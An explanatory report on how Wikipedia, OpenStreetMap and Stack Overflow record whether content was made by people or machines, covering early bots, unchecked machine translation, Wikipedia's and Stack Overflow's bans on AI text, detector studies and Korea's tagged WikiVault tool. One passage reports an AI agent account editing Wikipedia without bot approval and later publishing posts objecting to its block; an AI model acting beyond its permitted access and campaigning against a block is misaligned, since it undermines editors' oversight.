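# Telling human-verified records from machine-made ones in Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and Stack Overflow

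## What shared knowledge bases record about who made what

Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and Stack Overflow are reference works that volunteers write and anyone can read for free. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that had more than 61 million articles in over 320 languages in 2023, according to *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on automated writing for the site. OpenStreetMap is a map of the world, stored as a database of roads, buildings, shops and other features. Stack Overflow collects programming questions and their answers. Many people encounter this material indirectly, through search engines, navigation apps and AI systems. AI developers use it both to train their models and to evaluate them.

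Each project records the provenance of its content, meaning who or what made it, from which source, when, and with which tool. For about twenty years, these records separated most of what programs had written from what people had written. But a contributor who pastes in text written by a program leaves the same record as one who wrote every word. This gap began to matter a great deal in late 2022, when language models, which produce fluent text on request, became available to anyone with a browser.

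### How a contribution becomes a stored record

A Wikipedia article starts when someone publishes a new page. Every later change, however small, creates a new version, and the software keeps all the earlier ones. The page's edit history lists each version with the time, the account (or a stand-in, if the contributor had not logged in), the change in size and an optional summary explaining the edit. Anyone can compare two versions or restore an old one. The software and some editing tools also attach edit tags, which are labels showing, for example, that an edit came from a phone or undid an earlier change.

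Wikipedia keeps an article's edit history for years. Some fifteen years after he first came across Wikipedia, the reporter David Brooks looked for whoever had started its article on Concord, New Hampshire. He told *Granite Geek*, a feature on the public radio station NHPR, that a bot, an automated program, had created the first version and no longer existed. The next editor had left the site, but Brooks was able to find and talk to the third, a software engineer named Derek Ramsey.

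OpenStreetMap stores objects instead of pages. A single point has coordinates, and a road or building outline is an ordered list of points. Key-value labels called tags describe the objects. For example, `highway=residential` marks a residential street. Mappers draw objects over aerial photographs or enter what they saw on the spot, then upload the work in a batch called a changeset. OpenStreetMap keeps the old versions of each object, with the account, time and changeset for every version. Changesets have their own tags, which usually include a comment and the name of the editing program, which the program adds automatically. There is often also a source tag, where the mapper states what the data came from.

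On Stack Overflow, one user asks a question and others answer. Every question and answer has its author's name and a timestamp, as well as a revision history, because other users may correct it. Users vote answers up or down, and the site displays the total. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, which usually means it solved the problem or the asker expected it to.

Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and Stack Overflow start recording a contribution when it is saved. Their servers receive the finished text or map shapes, but not the drafts, books or other web pages the contributor used. A program is named in the record only if it connects to the site itself, as a map editor does, or if its operator logs in under an account that identifies it.

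### Who wrote it, and who checked it

Arguments about machine text often confuse who wrote a statement with whether anyone checked it. The author is the person or program that produced the statement. A statement is a human-verified record if a person has compared it with a source or with the world and found that it matches, whoever or whatever wrote it. Human-written and machine-written statements can each be verified or unverified, and all four combinations occur.

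OpenStreetMap's *Automated Edits code of conduct*, the project's rules for bulk changes, discusses the label `playground=swingy`. The value looks like a misspelling of `swing`, but the mapper may have meant `springy`, the label for a toy that rocks on a spring. Someone who goes to the playground to look and then enters the right value has made a human-written, checked statement. Someone who stays at home and changes every `swingy` to `swing` by hand has made a human-written, unchecked one. The code treats the second person's work as an automated edit, since its scope includes "manually changing tags without adequate review". Under these rules, an edit is automated if nobody looked at each object, even if a person typed the change.

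The Egyptian Arabic edition of Wikipedia has many articles that were written by machine and not checked. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes how a few users there filled simple templates with English text that they had put through Google Translate, and published the results without looking for translation errors. Wikipedia's bot policy recommends the remaining combination, a machine author with a human check, as a way to create articles in large numbers. The program places its drafts on the working pages of a group of interested editors, who review each one before moving it into the encyclopedia.

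Pages can also move from one combination to another. In a 2002 debate on Wikipedia's talk page on bots (*Bots/Archive 1*), a supporter of generated articles pointed to the entry on Newton, Massachusetts, which a program had started and people had expanded. The edit history of such a page shows which figures the program added and which paragraphs people wrote, but not whether any of those people checked the figures against the original tables.

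The projects generally record authorship much better than they record checking. Wikipedia's verifiability rule says that readers must be able to check a claim against a published reliable source, so its articles carry footnotes, but a footnote is no evidence that any editor has checked the source. Votes for a Stack Overflow answer may come from programmers who ran the code or from programmers who just liked the look of it. A shop that has stayed unchanged on OpenStreetMap for nine years may still be open, or it may be on a street that no mapper has visited since.

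### Machine-made content before chatbots

Programs were adding articles to Wikipedia within a year or so of its launch. Wikipedia's *History of Wikipedia bots* lists several hundred entries that contributors imported in February 2002 from a US government glossary of telecommunications, and others from a Bible dictionary then about a century old. People had written the text of these entries, and software only copied it. The program that Reeves and Simperl count as the first Wikipedia bot instead generated sentences from numbers.

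The bot was called rambot, and its operator was Ramsey, the engineer whom Brooks later traced. Between 18 and 26 October 2002 it created roughly 30,000 articles on American towns and cities by inserting census and geographic data, such as a town's location and population, into a fixed template. According to reframetech's *My Colleague the Robot* (2017), an article on how people and bots work together on Wikipedia, the English edition then had only about 50,000 articles. Brooks put the growth at about 40 per cent in a week, but these figures would make it higher. On his user page, *User:Ram-Man*, Ramsey says he is best known for having "authored" these articles with rambot and similar techniques, which is a fair description, although "authored" is a loose word for filling in a template by program.

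An error in the data corrupted about 2,000 of the new articles, which volunteers had to deal with. Rambot's output also swamped the list of recent changes that editors watch for mistakes and vandalism. Many in the community wanted to stop using bots, at least for a time, but they eventually chose to permit them under strict conditions.

Bots continued to generate articles, with mixed success. From 2008, a bot called ClueBot II wrote entries on asteroids from a NASA database. According to Wikipedia's essay on bot-created articles, it wrote about 20,000 of them, and editors eventually judged most of the asteroids too obscure for their own articles and redirected the pages. The articles were easy to find because one account had created them all.

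Bots created a much larger share of articles in some smaller language editions of Wikipedia than in the English one. Alshahrani, Alshahrani and Matthews (2023), in *DEPTH+*, counted the bot-created articles in 320 editions, using Wikimedia's statistics up to the end of March 2023. Bots had created 2.52 per cent of articles in English, 55.52 per cent in Serbo-Croatian, 58.22 per cent in Vietnamese and 99.61 per cent in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Nearly all the bot-created articles in Cebuano came from a single program, Lsjbot, which wrote more than six million articles.

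Text from such programs is repetitive. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, searched the non-English editions for near-duplicates using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of text fragments two articles share by the number of distinct fragments in the pair. Identical articles score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. With a threshold of 0.85, they flagged 28.33 per cent of all non-English articles, largely in editions known to consist mostly of bot-written pages. Those articles are so short that they held only 8.18 per cent of the characters.

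The *DEPTH+* count puts the share of bot-created articles in Egyptian Arabic at 0.0 per cent. This is badly misleading because it counted only articles from accounts in the site's official bot group or with "bot" in their names. The people who mass-produced articles in Egyptian Arabic used neither kind of account. Alshahrani and colleagues found a year later that two ordinary registered accounts had created 1,436,430 and 113,468 articles, together over 95 per cent of the edition. The site's records class all the edition's articles as human-created. It is less certain how many are unchecked template translations. They report more than a million, but also give a share of 42.72 per cent, which would be about 690,000. Nearly half of the edition's articles have fewer than fifty words. In May 2020 the stewards, volunteers with authority across all the language editions, removed both users' local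 administrator rights, citing abuse of those rights and the unauthorised mass creation of articles.

Provenance had therefore already failed on a large scale before anyone had a chatbot. This took no advanced technology, since somebody just ran a program without logging in as a bot.

### The rules that kept bots traceable

A bot needs permission from the Bot Approvals Group before it may edit the English Wikipedia. The group is a committee of programmers and other editors that has existed in some form since 2004. Dozens of other language editions have a similar policy or body, mostly based on the English model, according to *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018).

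The operator first creates a separate account, normally with "Bot" at the end of its name, and links it to their own. They then file a public request describing exactly what the bot will do, and other editors comment. A member of the group usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. If the trial goes well and the task has support, the group approves it, and an official adds the account to the "bot" user group. Editors call this membership the bot flag. Approval covers only the stated task, and the group can withdraw it. The operator remains responsible for any damage, and administrators may block an unapproved bot. Creating pages on a large scale needs approval even if a person is partly involved. The policy sets no exact limit but includes a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50" pages.

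With this record, a researcher can count bot-written articles, a reader can see that a program wrote the page, and an editor who finds a systematic error can list every page the account responsible has edited.

Geiger (2011) explains in *The Lives of Bots* that edits from accounts flagged as bots are hidden by default from the list of recent changes, so that editors do not spend time reviewing them. Bots were then making about 16 per cent of all edits to the English Wikipedia, so this saved editors considerable time. But the flag that identifies a machine as the author also makes it less likely that a person will look at the individual edit. People examined the program instead, during its trial. This is sensible for a bot that copies population figures into a template, since a program that handles the first hundred towns correctly will probably handle the next thousand too, unless the data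 are wrong, as they were for 2,000 of rambot's articles.

Under OpenStreetMap's code of conduct, anyone planning an automated edit should describe it on a public wiki page, including how they will choose which objects to change, and discuss it beforehand with the mappers whose area or subject it affects. No committee approves the plan, and some edits are exempt, such as fixes to blatant typing errors and reversals of vandalism. When the edit goes ahead, the operator should start with a small number of changes, keep the data needed to reverse them, and make the script's work identifiable through a separate account or a label. The changeset must carry a comment, a link to the documentation, and the label `mechanical=yes` or `bot=yes`. Other mappers may revert automated edits that ignore these rules as soon as they discover them. According to the code, if someone mixes unlabelled automated edits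 with ordinary ones and nobody can tell them apart, undoing the bad edits will destroy some good ones.

Both systems rely on the operator's good faith. An account name shows who held the password, but only custom links it to whether a person or a program produced the edit. Geiger describes a case from November 2006 in which the account of AntiVandalBot, a program that removed vandalism, was used to run for the English Wikipedia's highest disciplinary committee and post a statement to voters. The bot's operator, who normally kept strictly separate accounts for himself and the program, denied that he was acting through the bot, though a human had written the words. On the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, machine-made text appeared under a person's name, more than a million times if the higher estimate is right.

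### What changed after November 2022

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, producing articles by machine required some programming, a source of structured data and a template for each kind of subject. Afterwards, a contributor could ask the chatbot for three paragraphs on a nineteenth-century bridge, paste the reply into Wikipedia's edit window and publish it. Wikipedia stores the text, the time, the contributor's account and any summary they choose to type. On Stack Overflow, an answer pasted from a chatbot appears under the user's name and is open to votes like any other. If an OpenStreetMap mapper copies the labels for a shop from a chatbot's reply into the usual editing software, the changeset names that software, not the chatbot.

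When a person copies text from a chatbot and pastes it into one of these sites, no edit tag marks it as machine-made, because the chatbot never connected to the site. The sites could log that a large block of text arrived at once, but that would prove little, since careful writers also compose elsewhere and paste.

The older rules do not cover this kind of contribution either. Wikipedia's bot policy defines a bot as a program that needs no human decisions after its operator launches it. Tools that leave the decision to the person using them need no separate account, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph and publishes it has formally made that decision. One article an evening is also far below any threshold for mass creation. The repetition that made template-based articles easy to spot is largely gone, since a language model can word each page differently.

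As Reeves and Simperl read Wikipedia's policies in 2025, an editor had to credit an AI system only if the process was fully automated, with no human oversight. Text written almost entirely by a machine could therefore enter Wikipedia with no record that a machine wrote it. They cite a research project that generated Hindi articles from structured data. The articles were added to Wikipedia from an anonymous account, although people had contributed little to them. Reeves and Simperl expected generative AI to make the problem worse, and suggested a notice on each article's discussion page stating what the AI had contributed and how much.

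Contributors can already disclose machine-written text in the edit summary, but many will not, so a missing label doesn't indicate who wrote the text. In a Wikipedia edition whose bot operators followed the rules, an edit from an ordinary account used to be decent evidence that a human had written it. Now it is evidence only that a human, or something using a human's account, submitted it. The edit history doesn't record whether that person read the text closely or opened the sources it cites, and it didn't before 2022 either.

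There are four competing proposals for how the projects should handle machine-written text. Some contributors want to keep it out, arguing that volunteers cannot check it as fast as others can paste it. Others would allow it with a label, so that readers and later users can decide how to treat it. A third group thinks the check matters more than the author, and wants the projects to record who compared a claim with its source and when. The fourth proposal is to preserve dated copies from before machine text spread, as a stock of mostly human writing that later edits cannot alter.

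## The case for keeping machine-written text out

Some volunteers want Wikipedia and Stack Overflow to refuse all machine-written text. They argue that a collection known to be human-written is valuable because nobody can rebuild it once machine-written text is mixed in. Ellia Lebleu discussed this aim in an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on 21 October 2026. Lebleu is a doctoral student in AI and a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who have searched Wikipedia for machine-written passages since 2023. IBTimes UK's report on the interview, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), described the site as protecting a "purely human-written corpus".

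Editors cannot search Wikipedia for pasted chatbot text, because the edit history shows only which account saved it, whereas they can search for every footnote to a newspaper that turns out to have invented its stories. Machine-written text also spreads when people copy it from one page to another. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings university classes and other newcomers to Wikipedia, screened its participants' work with a detector called Pangram. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, the detector flagged several practice pages whose owners had written nothing with AI. They had copied a section from an existing article to work on, and someone else had already added machine-written text to it. If they had published their expanded versions, the passage would have entered the edit history again under another person's name.

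The English Wikipedia is not purely human-written. Bots had created about 2.5 per cent of its articles by 2023, and contributors had more than three years to paste in chatbot text before the site banned it. Editors can trace the bot articles through the accounts that created them, but they can't trace the pasted text in the same way, so the ban protects a collection that already contains some machine-written text in places nobody can list. A mostly human collection may still be well worth having, but each unmarked addition makes it less valuable as a collection of known origin.

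Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer AI models make things up less often, but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (TechCentral.ie, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). He concluded that Wikipedia would not let AI itself edit articles because "you can't really trust it enough" (eNCA, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). He did see a use for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in alerting editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss.

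Wales objects because the models are unreliable, and he would presumably drop the objection if they became reliable enough. The argument about mixing would still apply, because even if every machine-written sentence were correct, someone who needed human-written text could no longer pick it out. Many supporters of a ban hold both positions, but the English Wikipedia's rules mostly give reliability as the reason.

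### How the English Wikipedia arrived at a ban

Broad proposals to regulate machine-written text on the English Wikipedia failed in 2023 and 2024, including one that would have required contributors to disclose it. Most of the site's rules come from discussions open to any editor, and a proposal needs wide agreement to pass. Lebleu told the news site 404 Media, in remarks reposted on Poliverso, that machine-written text often has recognisable features, such as certain word choices or lists with bold headings, but these are rarely conclusive. "We don't want to mistakenly delete something just because it sounds like AI," Lebleu said.

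In August 2025 Wikipedia editors agreed on a much narrower rule, G15, which covers pages that a language model generated and no person reviewed. It makes them eligible for "speedy deletion", which means a single administrator can delete them without the usual discussion of at least seven days. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reason: bogus content that takes moments to generate is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

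G15 avoided the earlier difficulty by ignoring style. One sign that counts under G15 is text meant for the person using the chatbot, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or a remark about the date of the model's last training update. Another is a reference that cannot be right, such as a link that never existed, a citation to a work on an unrelated subject, or an ISBN (the standard number for books) with an incorrect last digit. That digit is calculated from the ones before it, so a number made up at random fails the check about nine times in ten.

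Anyone who had read the page once, or tried to open its references, would probably have noticed these faults, so they are good evidence that nobody did, and that a machine wrote the page. In *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) describes how volunteers clean up such articles and says that a high detector score is not enough for G15. The rule also applies to few pages. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the site's practice but isn't a policy, describes the accepted signs as "fairly technical" and seldom applicable.

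Wikipedia's next step was a guideline on writing articles with large language models. Editors should generally follow guidelines, although exceptions may apply. The first version took effect on 24 November 2025, according to Willison (2025), and consisted of two sentences and a summary that read "Don't do it." It stated that the models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". A contributor could still add five machine-written paragraphs to an existing article, or argue that a heavily edited draft no longer counted as "from scratch".

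On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia editors closed this gap by 44 votes to 2. The revised guideline on writing with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content" in both new and existing articles. The German edition had adopted its own ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The English vote was far more lopsided, but 46 voters is a small turnout for a site with tens of thousands of active editors.

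The English guideline has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to improve their own writing and adopt some of its suggestions after reviewing them, "provided the LLM doesn't introduce content of its own". One version of the guideline calls these suggestions "refinements", while the version quoted a week after the vote in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allows only "basic copyedits". Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation lets them keep the raw output on a personal or draft page while they work on it, but they must immediately tag it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages.

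The guideline also requires "more evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs" before editors can sanction one another for breaking the ban, because some people naturally write like a language model. They should look instead at whether the text meets the site's content policies and at what else the accused editor has recently contributed.

The standard for acting on the text itself is lower. According to the information page, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote a passage needn't identify a specific error before acting on it. They may presume that the passage is unsuitable, and whoever added it has to demonstrate otherwise. The page also says that the origin is very often uncertain. Its example of when editors can be sure is when someone who has created many articles says, when asked, that AI generated them.

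Another case in March 2026 involved TomWikiAssist, an English Wikipedia account run by an AI agent. The agent wrote and edited articles without a person pasting in the text. Its operator had not obtained bot approval, so administrators blocked the account, as they could have blocked an unapproved census script twenty years earlier. The account didn't hide that an AI ran it, so editors did not have to argue over whether its prose sounded machine-written. The agent later published blog posts objecting to the block.

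### What happened when people opened the sources

The most detailed evidence for a ban comes from Wiki Education, whose programmes bring in about 19 per cent of all new active editors on the English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2025, its staff noticed odd formatting in participants' work, such as bold words in unexpected places. They worried more about whether the text was accurate than about the formatting, which other editors could easily fix.

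Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, used the detector Pangram to check all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. It flagged 178 of them, just under 6 per cent. All of these dated from after ChatGPT's release, and the share flagged rose each term. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles' claims against the sources in their footnotes.

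Invented sources were expected, but only 7 per cent of the flagged articles, about a dozen, contained any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that at least one plausible sentence cited a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed in this way.

G15 would have caught few of these articles. An administrator can confirm in a minute that an ISBN is invalid, but an unsupported claim looks like a supported one until somebody finds and reads the source. Wiki Education's staff judged that most of the edits they eventually reverted had looked acceptable at first. A claim that fails the check may still be true, but readers have no way of knowing, and an encyclopedia built on verifiability cannot keep much text of that kind.

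The same fault appeared in Wikipedia's article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, which volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup list among their examples, according to 林. The article contained AI-written paragraphs citing real German and French sources, but the sources were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. Few English-speaking readers would have discovered this, since they would have had to find both works and read them in the original languages.

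Lebleu likewise said in the IEEE Spectrum interview that models now often find a real source and misdescribe it. This is partly because newer chatbots search for documents before they answer, while earlier ones produced references from memory and frequently made them up. The accuracy of the text has not improved as quickly as the references, so a quick look at the footnotes is less informative now than it was in 2023.

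Wiki Education's results, however, lack a comparison group. Its staff checked only articles that Pangram had flagged, and they knew about the flags. Students also misread sources without AI, so a fair comparison would be between the failure rates of machine-written and human-written articles by similar beginners. It is hard to believe that nearly every citation in an ordinary student's article would fail, so the difference is probably large, but the study did not measure it. Results from the models of 2022 to 2025 also do not show how well those of late 2026 would do, and Wiki Education acknowledged this uncertainty about the year ahead.

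The work of checking is a stronger point for the ban, because it depends less on that comparison. The staff spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the contributors had probably spent creating them. Wikipedia's information page describes an informal social contract in which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A contributor who pastes in a page after a minute's work leaves nearly all of that effort to a volunteer. Even a model that was right much more often would cause this problem, because somebody would still have to find out which of its claims were wrong.

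Since mid-2025, Wiki Education has told participants never to paste chatbot output into Wikipedia. It screens their edits in near real time with Pangram, an AI-text detector, and sends an automatic email when one is flagged. Based on the earlier trend, the organisation had expected about 25 per cent of its autumn 2025 participants to add AI-generated content to live articles, but Pangram flagged only 5 per cent for doing so. Of the 6,357 new editors that term, 217 received more than one alert of any kind, including alerts for practice pages.

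Supporters of the ban can reasonably take this as a sign that a clear rule with a stated reason changes what well-meaning beginners do. But Wiki Education measured the fall with the same detector that triggered its warning emails. Some participants may have stopped drafting with AI, and others may have learned to reword its output until the emails stopped. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update six months later, concedes that the organisation has "no good way" of estimating how much AI-generated text Pangram misses.

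### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

Stack Overflow acted much sooner than Wikipedia. Its moderators announced a temporary ban on answers from ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. They said that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low", and that the wrong answers typically looked like they might be good. Users were posting thousands of ChatGPT answers. Telling a good answer from a bad one often took a careful read by someone who knew the subject, and the site had too few such volunteers to keep up.

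The shortage of reviewers was more acute on Stack Overflow than on Wikipedia because its answers are harder to check. Wikipedia's articles have footnotes, so a patient reader with no special knowledge can often check a claim. An answer about a programming error usually rests only on its author's competence. To check it, someone has to understand the code or run it, preferably in the same conditions as the person who asked.

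Enforcing the ban led to open conflict between the moderators, who are volunteers elected by users, and the company that owns the site. At the end of May 2023 the company told moderators across its network of question-and-answer sites to stop removing posts or suspending users in nearly all cases where they merely suspected AI use. It argued that both detectors and human judgement were producing too many false accusations, and that these were driving away legitimate contributors. Moderators replied that the order made the ban unenforceable. They also objected that the company's private instructions were stricter than the public version.

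On 5 June 2023 many of the moderators went on strike. They stopped handling reports from users and shut down volunteer-run tools that caught spam. The strike lasted until early August, when the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use to remove a post as AI-generated.

Both sides had a point. If a tenth of the accusations are wrong, a site that suspends hundreds of people will wrongly suspend dozens, and a newcomer who loses an account over an answer they wrote themselves is unlikely to come back. But if nobody is allowed to use any of the available evidence to enforce a ban, it will stop only people who would obey it without enforcement. The English Wikipedia later dealt with the same dilemma by letting editors challenge a suspicious paragraph without having to prove anything about its contributor.

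Stack Overflow's temporary ban became standing policy and now covers all generative AI. The rule is stricter than Wikipedia's in one important way, because it forbids using AI to reword an answer as well as to write one. A contributor who has worked out a correct solution but explained it in clumsy English may not ask a chatbot to improve the wording.

### What the exceptions let in

Wikipedia's copyediting exception depends on a model being able to improve a passage's wording without changing its meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) tested this on essays people wrote in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The researchers asked language models to revise the essays using feedback that human readers had written at the time. Even when the models were told to correct only the grammar, the revised essays differed significantly in meaning from the originals.

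Small changes of this kind matter more in an encyclopedia than in an essay, since every sentence is supposed to match a source. Suppose an editor writes that a bridge was "reportedly" completed in 1842, because the only source is a local historian who was unsure of the date. A model asked to tighten the prose could well drop the adverb. The sentence would read better, but the footnote would no longer support it. The guideline warns that a model may go beyond the request in this way and change the text until the cited sources do not support it.

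The essay experiment does not show how often this happens on Wikipedia. The researchers compared complete revisions with the originals, whereas the guideline requires an editor to review the suggestions and adopt only some of them. An attentive editor who knows the source would restore "reportedly". The risk is greatest when an editor skims a page of corrections, finds most of them sensible and accepts them all.

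An edit made with a model's help looks like any other in the page history. Contributors are asked, on a non-binding information page, to mention in the edit summary that they used a model to generate or modify text, but the software does not check whether they do. An article's wording may therefore come partly from a machine even if everyone has obeyed the ban. Detectors do not help much either. In Wiki Education's experience, the detector Pangram never flagged the smallest corrections made with Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant.

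Supporters of the ban reply that these corrections, like a spellchecker's, are too slight to make an article machine-written. The information page limits basic copyediting to things such as spelling, punctuation, capitalization and simple formatting, with occasional minimal style changes such as splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that requires "fundamental rephrasing" counts as rewriting, which the ban covers. On this reading, the two permitted uses "hardly count as exceptions".

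This is a good reply for spelling and commas. It is less convincing for "removing redundant language", which the information page also permits, because a hedge like "reportedly" can easily look redundant. Contributors are also poor judges of where copyediting stops. Many of Wiki Education's flagged participants said they had only used Grammarly to copyedit. The organisation found that text composed by the tool's more advanced features did register as AI-generated. Some of these participants may have been making excuses, but others probably did not realise they had gone beyond copyediting, since the same program both corrects and composes text.

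The translation exception lets in far more machine wording, potentially a whole article at a time. Unchecked machine translation filled the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia with pages that its records class as human-created. The English rules guard against a repeat by requiring a person who knows both languages and a tag on the raw text while it waits for review. Translators must also credit the original article. Readers can learn from that credit where the content came from, but not whether a person or a model chose the English words. Wiki Education discourages its participants from using either exception.

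### Whether a ban makes people hide what they did

A ban also gives contributors a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Suppose a contributor writes in the edit summary that a chatbot drafted a paragraph and that they then checked every sentence against its source. Other editors can now be nearly certain of the paragraph's origin, which lets them remove it, and the contributor has to justify keeping it. If another contributor pastes in a similar paragraph, checks nothing and leaves the summary blank, editors must establish that a model wrote it before they can act on its origin. The rule therefore affects people who disclose the most, and over time it may lead to fewer statements about AI in the edit history.

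Wiki Education's experience suggests that concealment is common but far from universal. When instructors tried to verify flagged work, students often swore they had written it themselves, and some may have been telling the truth. Other participants reverted their own edits as soon as they learned by email that Pangram had flagged the text, and the information page mentions editors who admit to using AI when asked. This evidence doesn't show how many people would have volunteered that they used AI under a more permissive rule.

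Those who favour the ban can accept some loss of disclosure, because a volunteer would still have to check a labelled paragraph against its sources. They also expect a ban to prevent some machine-written text from arriving. Lebleu noted that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, sometimes refuses to write a Wikipedia article and cites the encyclopedia's rules, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026). If all the large providers did the same, people who did not know the rule would learn of it before they had any text to paste. Determined users could still turn to models that they can download and modify. Lebleu thought it too early to say how well the ban was working. AI agents produced Le Fil IA's summary, and the site states at the top of the article that no person read it before publication.

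Wiki Education advises never pasting text from a chatbot, but its practice is less strict. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to quote, for each claim, the paragraph in the source that supports it. If the contributor can do this, the text may return, even if a machine wrote it. Many instructors who tried the exercise with their students' work concluded that chatbots could not yet write verifiable articles.

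## The case for admitting machine contributions under a label

Contributors paste in machine-written text even when a project forbids it, as some newcomers did after Wiki Education told them never to. People who want to admit machine contributions under a label conclude that no rule will keep this text out, and that a project's members should at least know where it is.

The argument for labelling is strongest when a tool applies the label, because contributors then don't have to remember or volunteer to disclose machine use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred contributors want a machine's help. Under a ban, sixty drop the idea and forty go ahead without telling anyone. If the project instead offers a good tool that labels its own edits, all hundred use a machine, ninety of them through the tool. The project gets more machine-written text, but only ten people add it unlabelled,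 down from forty under the ban. Someone who needs the human-written part can remove the labelled edits and be left with far less unlabelled machine text than under the ban.

The argument fails if people who already submit machine text without disclosing it don't switch to the approved tool. Someone who prefers their own chatbot, or wants to pass as the author, has little reason to choose a tool that labels its output. The approved tool would then add new machine text to the unlabelled text already coming in.

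Bans may also drive contributors away from a project. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers, found that users posted fewer questions and answers after the ban took effect, and its supplementary analysis suggests that there were fewer first-time contributors. Reducing the number of answers was partly the moderators' aim, so the apparent loss of newcomers is more worrying. The ban's effect is hard to isolate because programmers were also starting to take their questions to ChatGPT, although the researchers checked their findings against Italy's temporary ban on the chatbot.

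### An approved tool on the Korean Wikipedia

The Korean Wikipedia has had a self-labelling tool, WikiVault, since spring 2025, when the English edition was moving towards its ban. A long-standing editor developed WikiVault with funding and testing from Wikimedia Korea, an association that supports the project. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened after the tool's introduction.

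The Korean Wikipedia was short of editors. One editor told the researchers that it had about a tenth as many articles as the English Wikipedia but only a fortieth as many active contributors. Korean-language sources are scarce for many subjects, so editors relied on translation to fill the gaps, which they found slow. General translation programs mishandled Wikipedia's markup, the codes that produce links, footnotes and information boxes.

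WikiVault has two workflows. In the translation workflow, an editor selects all or part of an English article and can add instructions. The tool tidies the markup and looks up the Korean counterparts of links and templates. A language model then translates the text, and the tool repairs any markup that is still broken. The editor sees the English and Korean versions side by side, makes any necessary changes and publishes directly to Wikipedia.

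In the drafting workflow, the editor describes a subject in ordinary language. WikiVault searches Google for sources, writes a short draft from them and formats them as footnotes. It leaves the editor to verify the sources and the facts.

Edits published through WikiVault appear in the page history with the edit tag `wikivault`, which Wikimedia Korea had requested so that people could track them. The developers also made editors switch the tool on in their preferences, a hurdle meant to keep people from creating many articles quickly and leaving others to clean up. The tool displays a notice that users must review its translations.

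WikiVault is an approved tool only in a loose sense. Wikipedia doesn't require a vote before someone releases an optional editing tool, and WikiVault's developers chose not to announce it during development. One interviewee expected an early announcement to start an "exhausting and unproductive" argument about AI in general. The wider community judged the tool only after people had begun using it.

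### What 55 editors produced

Song and colleagues interviewed ten WikiVault users and analysed the Korean Wikipedia's public edit records from July 2024 to 23 February 2026. The tool became available on 1 May 2025, so the records cover just under ten months of its use. One interviewee later became a co-author but did not analyse their own interview.

| | Korean Wikipedia | Made with WikiVault | Share |
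|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Added text (million bytes) | 813.7 | 220.0 | 27.0% |

Fifty-five people therefore used the tool to create about one in nine new articles and add over a quarter of the new text. The text figure should be read with care because it counts bytes, including footnotes and markup, and translated articles contain a lot of both. Most of the users knew the site well, and nearly 80 per cent had made more than a thousand edits before they first tried WikiVault.

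Almost all of this was translation. From July 2025, when edit summaries began to show reliably which workflow an editor had used, drafting accounted for 0.7 per cent of the articles created with WikiVault. One editor tried drafting an article on *gochujang-jjigae*, a Korean stew. The tool based its draft on blogs and columns that Wikipedia doesn't accept as sources, so the editor had to search for sources again. The Korean results are good evidence about machine translation by experienced editors, but little evidence of what would happen if beginners used a labelled tool to write articles from scratch.

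The researchers also paired 4,360 new WikiVault articles with similar ones that nobody had edited with the tool. Both articles in each pair were created in the same week, covered the same broad topic and had an English counterpart. The WikiVault articles started out 68 per cent longer and were still 65 per cent longer twelve weeks later. They were 13.6 percentage points more likely than their partners to lose some text in the week of their creation, and 1.9 points less likely to receive any edit from a person in the following week.

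The team matched existing articles into 1,767 pairs with similar readership, length and topics, and followed them for four weeks before and after the first WikiVault edit. In the week after that edit, the WikiVault articles were 8.2 percentage points more likely to receive another human edit. The difference had faded by the fourth week.

An article may keep its extra length because the translation is good or because nobody has reviewed it, and edit counts don't show which. Song and colleagues did not check whether the articles were accurate, whereas Wiki Education spent a month opening sources.

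These measurements were possible only because of the tag, which let anyone count the machine-assisted edits in Korea, see who had made them and follow the pages afterwards. On most of Wikipedia, researchers have to guess from the wording which edits involved a language model.

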